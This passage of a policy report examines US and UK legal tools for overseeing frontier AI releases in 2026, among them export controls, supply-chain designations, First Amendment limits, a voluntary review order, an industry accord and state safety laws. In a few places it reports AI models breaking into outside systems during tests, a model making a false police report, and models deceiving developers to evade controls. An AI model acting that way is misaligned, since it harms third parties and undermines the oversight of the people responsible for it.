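On the ordinary reading of the export rules, using a hosted model is probably not an export, but a court may never get to apply that reading. ECRA exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies (U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024)). BIS therefore does not have to consult the public before it acts, and a developer cannot ask a judge to review the decision in the normal way.

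A challenger can still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, explained how hard this claim is to win. Commerce had restricted exports to a textile company in Xinjiang over forced labour. The company argued that the section on such listings concerned weapons, terrorism and similar threats, not human rights. The federal appeals court in Washington held that this was not enough, because a challenger has to show that the agency broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory", not just make a reasonable argument about what the statute means. The court also deferred to the executive on national security and relied on a clause that lets Commerce take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, unless the law otherwise prohibits it.

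Changji Esquel had cited a pending bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power. The court replied that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear limit. That reasoning weakens the argument from the Remote Access Security Act, which critics of the Anthropic letter rely on heavily.

A challenger might do better to attack the procedure. Section 4817 ties its controls to technologies identified through an interagency process. But S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the Anthropic directive had no interagency review and needed none. If the government relied on section 4817 alone, the interagency requirement could be the kind of specific command that the court in *Changji Esquel* was looking for. Commerce would answer that the military-intelligence regulation gave it an independent ground.

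No court has decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, argued in June 2026 that the directive exceeded the authority granted by both ECRA and the emergency-powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once its access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Anthropic did not sue over the directive. A short order can therefore achieve its purpose and end before a judge rules on it, which makes the power useful to officials even if its legal basis is doubtful.

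Even a valid export order would be a blunt way to oversee models, because it has no public test for which models are too dangerous. The Cato Institute argued that if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should apply them to many more models from other laboratories. The legal theory would also not cover a developer with no foreign users or staff, although no frontier developer fits that description.

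### Purchasing and supply-chain designations

The government can refuse to buy a model that it has not tested. A purchasing contract can require notice of new versions, access for testers and a minimum test score, and these terms bind the seller because the seller has agreed to them. The government needs no new law to do this, but the contract controls only what the government uses, so a developer could decline it and sell to everyone else.

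Supply-chain designations put more pressure on a company. In March 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company. The designation followed a dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

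The Department of War used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the department's own procurement, and section 4713 of Title 41 is part of a broader law on federal purchasing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Each statute has its own procedure for court challenges, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

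In August 2026, a district judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the challenged actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech and that Anthropic should have had a hearing before it lost its rights. Immediately after those actions, the government was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic, and it later discussed using Mythos in sensitive settings. The judge found this conduct inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its software. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

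The appeals court in Washington has been less receptive. In April it refused to pause the other designation, which MeriTalk says bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), but they gave more weight to the military's need to choose its suppliers during a conflict. At the May hearing, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon first had to try less intrusive measures, such as not buying the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The case was still open in late August.

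The government may choose a supplier that accepts its terms, but under the California ruling it may not use a security label to punish a company for criticising it. A designation meant to force a developer into safety testing would face the same questions about purpose and fair process. Even a lawful designation doesn't stop the developer from releasing a model to ordinary customers.

### Would a licence violate the First Amendment?

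Congress could create a licence by statute, which would solve most of the problems of authority. The licence would still have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

The rules for licensing speech come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it and was convicted, though the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out three safeguards. The censor must prove that the speech is unprotected. It must grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. The court must then decide quickly.

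A frontier licence modelled on drug approval would fail these requirements because it puts the burden of proof on the developer and treats the regulator's silence as a refusal. The legality of such a licence therefore depends largely on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

Two cases about encryption come closest to answering that. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the code was expression and that the licensing rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. The decision is often cited, but it binds no court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment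 protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that courts should consider what code does, as well as what it expresses, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Supporters of a licence can build on that second part of *Junger*. Nobody reads billions of weights to learn an author's ideas, and a system that breaks into computer networks does more than speak. On this view, the licence regulates a dangerous function, as drug law does. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a permit scheme that isn't based on the content of speech doesn't need the *Freedman* procedure if it has clear standards and allows effective court review.

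Opponents can answer that a language model mostly produces words, so an examiner who decides whether it is too dangerous is judging which words the public may have. That is a decision about content, and it gives officials leverage over companies whose views they dislike. The Anthropic ruling makes this fear hard to dismiss.

The opponents' argument is stronger for some dangers than others. A licence based on whether a model can carry out a cyberattack regulates conduct, while one based on whether it can explain how to make a pathogen comes closer to regulating information, even if the government's reason is just as good. Publishing open weights is more like Bernstein's publication of source code than selling access to a hosted model is, so licensing may face the greatest constitutional risk for releases that nobody can recall. A cautious drafter would include the *Freedman* safeguards anyway: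 a fixed deadline, a burden of proof on the government and a fast decision by a judge. These would make the scheme more like a power to block releases than a true licence.

These limits also apply to informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it objected to and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. Mondaq (2026) asks how voluntary the federal review of AI models can be now that the government has used export controls against a developer, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the system de facto licensing. A developer relying on *Bantam Books* would have to prove that officials threatened it rather than asked, and that releasing a model counts as speech. It would also have to show a continuing injury. The Second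 Circuit (2020) dismissed Stagg's challenge to arms-export licensing because the company was no longer at risk from the rules it objected to.

### When an agency relies on an old statute

The major questions doctrine also limits what an agency can do without a new law. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. Requiring a licence for every frontier model would surely qualify, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 does not clearly authorise that. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is a harder case, because Congress did tell the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies. Courts also usually defer more to the executive on national security.

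*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. Moloney (2025) finds the courts' rollback of agency power particularly worrying for BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security". The danger to BIS may be smaller, because *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and ECRA exempts export controls from the relevant part of it. The decision would matter more for a new AI agency working under an ordinary statute. Congress could protect such an agency by defining the covered models itself and stating expressly which decisions it leaves to the agency.

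### The British position

Britain has no frontier AI statute. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is not a regulator, and tests models only with their developers' consent. Ministers may sign agreements much as a private person could, but the *Case of Proclamations* (1610) established that the Crown cannot create an offence by announcement. A British minister who wanted to order a developer to submit a model would therefore face much the same obstacle as an American president.

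Existing British statutes leave similar gaps. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or unwind takeovers of AI companies, but it deals with ownership and control, not product releases. The Export Control Act 2002 covers transfers of technology, but it protects the publication of information unless interference is necessary.

The main difference from the United States is that British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament could write a licensing law with far less fear of the courts than Congress could. If the law interfered too much with freedom of expression, a judge could declare it incompatible with that right under the Human Rights Act, but it would remain in force until Parliament changed it. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The harder problem would be reach, because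 most of the models that UK AISI tests come from American companies, which could respond to a British licence by releasing a model everywhere else first.

### Existing powers against the six functions

| Power | Notice | Access | Standard | Hold | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research agreement | By consent | By consent | Only if agreed | Only if agreed | Only if agreed | Developers that sign |
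| Executive order alone | None from companies | None | Can guide officials | None | None | Federal agencies |
| Defense Production Act | Strong | Partial: reports and inspection | None | Doubtful | None | Companies in the United States |
| Export controls | Weak: through licence applications | Indirect, through bargaining | None published for models | Strong in practice, legally doubtful for hosted models | The same; none for published weights | Developers with foreign users or staff |
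| Purchasing and designations | By contract | By contract | By contract | Government use only | Government use and some contractors' work | Companies that sell to the government or its contractors |
| UK testing agreement | By consent | By consent | None agreed | None | None | Developers that cooperate |

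## Voluntary review under government pressure: the United States in 2026

Between April and July 2026, the US government influenced who could use several of the most capable American models, although no AI law required their developers to wait for its approval. Officials issued one formal order, under export-control law, and otherwise relied mostly on requests. Much of what the public knows about those requests comes from unnamed sources.

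### Mythos and the unsigned draft

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it let only a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government use it, according to Mondaq. Anthropic chose these partners itself, through its Project Glasswing programme. The administration then reportedly refused to let the company widen the group. The episode is weak evidence for either side in the argument about licensing, because it is the least documented of the year and outsiders can't tell whether officials invoked a legal power or simply objected.

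By early May, White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for a more regular process. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House's cyber office was working on a separate rule requiring the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state or local governments used them. Some officials went further and publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

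The drafters did not adopt that comparison. In late May, Trump abruptly decided not to sign an order that would have asked developers for access up to 90 days before wider release. Even that draft ruled out compulsory licensing, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. That seems to be the main change, since *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) described the signed text as nearly identical to the leaked draft.

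### What the June order provides

Executive Order 14409 lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

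In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe them as a period before release in general, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* did so in August. Under the order, the government gets access first, then the partners, then the public, with no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. A developer that follows the whole sequence could therefore keep a model from the public for much longer than 30 days. But the 30 days are a maximum, and the order doesn't oblige anyone to wait for a result.

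The text the White House published leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact, so a developer could complete the voluntary process and still receive a binding order from an agency.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provided no new money and that the sensitive details agencies collected about models could attract attackers. Developers that joined might also face closer questioning about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

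### The Fable 5 directive

Claude Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use. Mondaq reported that Anthropic gave the government a preview before the release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. The Commerce Department nevertheless imposed export controls on 12 June, within days of the release. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the more powerful model, which Anthropic had not released publicly. The department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off worldwide.

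The department acted on reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic objected that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). At least 100 AI executives, cybersecurity experts and academics wrote to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director to express concern about the administration's moves.

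The cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos objected to the export ban on technical grounds in Tech Policy Press' *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. He thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding software bugs, but that its lead over other models varied from test to test and Anthropic had exaggerated it. If he is right, an attacker cut off from Anthropic's models could have switched to a rival's with little loss. But Stamos conceded that Mythos was especially good at writing working exploits, the code that turns a known bug into an attack. That gives some support to the government's worry about Mythos, but less to any worry about Fable, the only one of the two that the public could use.

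On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. In the meantime, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, which might let it obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. The government published no test the models had to pass to return, so other developers could not learn from the case how to avoid the same treatment.

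### The request to limit GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still off, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request, citing one unnamed source. OpenAI soon confirmed it, which makes this the best documented of the informal interventions. The company launched its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in a limited preview for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

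OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step towards broader availability in the coming weeks and said it would work with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. In a memo to employees reported by The Information, Altman wrote that the limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model".

OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear how much control the government had over the list, including whether officials could remove names. A company can share names without asking for approval. Quartz (2026) nevertheless described the partners as government-vetted.

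Seeing a rival lose its best product under the Fable directive may have made OpenAI less likely to refuse a smaller launch. But fear of similar treatment can't be the whole reason OpenAI agreed so readily, because according to Axios' source, it had been working with the administration on the release since before the directive.

### Gold Eagle and the list of trusted partners

The June order also directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse for software flaws by 2 July. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. AI and cybersecurity companies use it to share information with operators of critical infrastructure, such as utilities and banks. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicated work and confirm that each reported flaw is real. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws to fix first, according to *White House launches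 AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The White House declined to name the companies involved.

Three days later CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had begun to dictate who could use the newest models before general release. Accounts of that report differ on whether government approval was already required. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now required it. Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said CNBC's sources claimed only that future rollouts could require approval, possibly through Gold Eagle.

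The weaker version is safer to rely on. The order's description of the clearinghouse covers finding and fixing software flaws and doesn't mention access to models. Another part of the order gives the government a role in choosing trusted partners, but only together with a developer that has opted in.

A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves model releases. The official said that developers deal with the government by choice and that decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies", Quartz reported. This accurately describes what the June order requires, but it is harder to reconcile with the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited because the government had asked it to.

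By September, a place on the White House's early-access list was possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. Companies were still confused about how to get one.

### The unpublished framework of August

The administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews by its 1 August deadline and presented it to companies three days later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. This is odd, because the order had told agencies to design the framework with AI developers.

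The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework's contents are therefore known only second-hand. Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way, and the 30-day review in press reports matches the limit in the June order.

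The most important reported detail is an exemption for open-source and open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, attributed it to three unnamed people, who said the framework would focus on the top models from American developers. The exemption may do little harm for now, since open models did not yet match the best American ones. A threshold based on cyber capability would leave out weaker models anyway, so the exemption makes a difference only when an open model becomes capable enough to qualify. Early review would matter most at that point, because nobody can recall an open model after release.

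CBS News reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It remained secret on 13 October, when Conner listed questions it had left open. One was whether a developer that joined could still share its models with foreign governments. This matters to UK AISI, which depends on American developers for most of the models it tests.

Secrecy also puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. The August meeting included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from companies outside that group. Semafor pointed out that a firm that had not been briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. It would have to accept terms it hadn't read or risk an intervention like the one against Fable 5.

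### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. The White House responded on 29 September with a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent them from gaining unintended access to technical systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Both report to an independent board committee, which must make sure the company fixes any problems.

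The Accord covers more kinds of danger than the June order, which deals only with cyber capabilities. But its controls operate inside the company, and none gives the government access to a model. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. The Accord carries no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A customer may therefore never learn that an auditor found a serious fault.

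On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. At its launch it had no assigned role in enforcing the Accord, and Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

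Within a week the Force had made its own demand, according to *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. On 10 October the Force reportedly told AI companies to alert federal authorities at once when agents escape control, or face consequences. The broadcaster linked the demand to a false murder report that an Anthropic model had made to the Philadelphia police, an incident the company took more than two months to disclose to them. TRT Haber called the demand binding but cited no law, and a claim this significant needs better evidence than one foreign news report.

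Two days later Kupor made a similar point on the record, saying that developers must test models before release and notify the government when problems arise. He told CNBC that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He mentioned existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as legal tools. Courts generally apply such laws after harm has occurred, so the laws would rarely help an official stop a release.

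The Accord's signatories agreed to deadlines on 3 December, after meeting members of the task force. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Accord has no penalties, so missing the December deadline would mainly embarrass the companies.

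A company can also meet the deadline by hiring an auditor for a narrow review. To judge the deadline's effect, outsiders would need to know which models the auditor may examine, how thoroughly, and whether anyone outside the company will see the findings.

### Does this amount to a de facto licence?

Anthropic needed no permission to release Fable 5, and the government had to act to stop it. In this respect, the American arrangement works more like a power to block than a licence. The directive then created a licence requirement for foreign users, but this requirement came from export law and ended after 18 days.

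A de facto licence depends on what developers expect to happen if they don't wait. No public case shows a developer refusing a request to delay and then suffering for it. Anthropic's case comes closest, but it had shown officials the model beforehand, and nothing public suggests that they asked it to delay the release. So the Fable directive is poor evidence that the government punishes defiance. It does show that cooperating doesn't protect developers, which may put more pressure on them to get clear consent first.

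GPT-5.6 fits the definition better, because OpenAI held back a general release at the government's request when no statute required it to. But one release isn't enough to show that a system exists. If CNBC's sources are right that the government now approves trusted partners, there is a de facto licence for early access. The White House denies approving releases, and the documents that could settle the question are secret.

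It is also unclear who decides. The Commerce Department issued the Fable directive, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and OpenAI said only that the request about GPT-5.6 came from the government. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's AI team as "taking shape on the fly" as key officials left. A developer could satisfy one office and still hear an objection from another.

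No published standard specifies when a model is safe enough to release. The NSA's benchmark only determines which models are covered. The concern about Fable was that users could bypass its safeguards, but a rule against every such weakness would probably block the release of all frontier models. In 2025, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards after months of joint work to strengthen them. A workable standard would have to specify how hard safeguards must be to bypass and how much damage a bypass could lead to.

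Companies' options for appeal are just as limited. Neither the June order nor export law gives them an ordinary way to challenge a decision in court, and Anthropic negotiated its models' return instead of suing. OpenAI had even less to challenge because it received only a request, which left the formal decision with the company.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 launch, and possibly early access since July, but it is too strong a term for the industry as a whole. Open models are reportedly exempt, and the government's formal position is that developers may release a model without asking permission.

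### The defence and its critics

The strongest argument for informal review is that the danger arrived before any law could be passed to address it. The House Republican Policy Committee warned in its summary of the order that models can find unknown software flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex attacks with little human help. If defenders get such a model weeks before everyone else, they can repair their systems first. A senior official made a similar case for Gold Eagle, telling Gold that AI was finding flaws on a scale the government had never seen.

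Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the June order as a "voluntary and phased approach" that would put critical infrastructure first, TechTarget reported. Officials can also adjust such an approach from one model to the next, whereas Congress might take years to correct a mistake in a statute. Kupor also argued against slowing development in general, saying that America's adversaries would not stop. That is a reason to keep reviews short, but it doesn't justify keeping their rules secret.

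Urgency is a good defence of what the government did in June, but that defence weakens with each month the framework stays unpublished. Trump has also undercut it by repeatedly calling warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The government has a reason to keep its benchmark classified, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on it. But the order does not call for the rest of the framework to be secret. Officials could publish the timetable, the criteria for choosing partners and the name of the responsible office without revealing the test questions.

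Businesses say they cannot plan under these conditions. In late July, days before the framework was due, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary as open questions. Gold reported widespread calls from the AI industry for more consistent regulation. According to Mondaq, companies outside the United States may suddenly lose a model that their work depends on. A State Department representative told Combs that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies are compatible. That may be true as policy, but it does not give foreign customers any warning of the next shutdown.

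Favouritism is another worry. The agencies that review a model also help to choose its early partners, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* pointed out. The order sets no detailed criteria for that choice, so officials could use it against companies they dislike. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected to a few people controlling a powerful expressive technology without transparency or democratic accountability.

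The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes these fears more plausible, since a federal judge later found that its supply-chain designation of the company was unlawful retaliation. But no public evidence shows that the Fable directive had the same motive, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit a model, so hostility to Anthropic is unlikely to explain everything. Published criteria would help honest officials as much as worried developers, because both could point to a rule when someone alleged bias.

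Critics also say the Accord leaves too much to the companies. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, said oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quoted her alongside Senator Elizabeth Warren, who argued that technology executives cannot be trusted to police themselves. Kupor has promised that the government won't simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work, but as of early December the Accord gave officials no way to check.

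### Scores on the six functions

| Function | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Partial | Developers can bring a model to the government while still building it, but only if they choose to. The reported demand for immediate incident reports has no known legal basis. |
| Access | Partial | The June order offers up to 30 days, by consent. The Accord gives access to auditors whom the companies hire. |
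| Standard | Weak | A classified threshold decides which models are covered. No published threshold decides which may be released. |
| Hold | Partial, and informal | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when asked. The order itself gives officials no power to delay a release. |
| Recall | Strong in practice for hosted models, doubtful in law | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after the directive. Nobody can recall published weights. |
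| Coverage | Uneven | The largest American developers take part. The framework reportedly exempts open models, and smaller developers may not know its terms. |

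## How to impose duties without a licence: laws in force

A law can bind a developer without giving officials a veto over its models. The legislature imposes duties on the company, such as writing a safety plan, following it and reporting accidents, and a public authority punishes breaches. The developer still chooses the release date. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws of this kind. The EU's law also lets officials examine a model and order it off the market.

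Supporters argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with compulsory transparency because prescriptive rules can't keep pace with the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes similar reasoning behind California's law. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. How well this works depends on the checking, and the state laws provide much less of it than the EU's law does.

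### Which developers the state laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

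New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought in California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also removed a rule the legislature had passed that prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have given New York a legal standard for release, though a vague one.

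The revenue test spares small companies, but it measures the developer's size rather than the model's danger. A small laboratory that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a basic report and notify the state of incidents. If it doesn't, California's attorney general cannot fine it under SB 53, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. New York's main penalties have the same gap.

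### What a large developer has to do

The central duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

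The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal use. But SB 53 only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and it sets no minimum result. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter, since the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

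Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish the report on the day they release the model, so the state may have no time to react beforehand.

The state laws deal with internal use more directly than the voluntary agreements do. Every three months, a large developer in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, whereas a developer in New York or Illinois needs that state's agreement to change the schedule.

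Employees give officials another way to learn about a problem. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so other engineers must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Connecticut has passed a narrower law that focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Baker McKenzie's Jonathan Tam.

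### Which incidents the states will hear about

New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. All three states require a report in four situations:

- someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
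- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under this definition, a developer whose frontier model weights were stolen would have no duty to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The break-ins of summer 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems during tests, probably don't qualify either, unless a model deceived its developer in the process. Singer and colleagues list unauthorised access to external databases among the dangers now documented, and say California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Adding weight theft and unauthorised access to the definition would be a good start.

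### Filings, enforcers and penalties

From 1 January 2027, New York will forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless the developer has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The rule works as a company register rather than a licence, because the statute gives the regulator no express power to reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty is $1,000 for each day without a filing. Illinois has a similar rule that starts on the same day.

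| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
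| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
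| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

The Illinois penalty figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Whether penalties of this size deter a developer depends on what compliance would cost it. New York's office can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so the state's law could become more demanding without another vote by the legislature. All of this assumes Congress doesn't override the state laws.

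### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, including whether it followed its own plan. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the plan is good enough or test the model.

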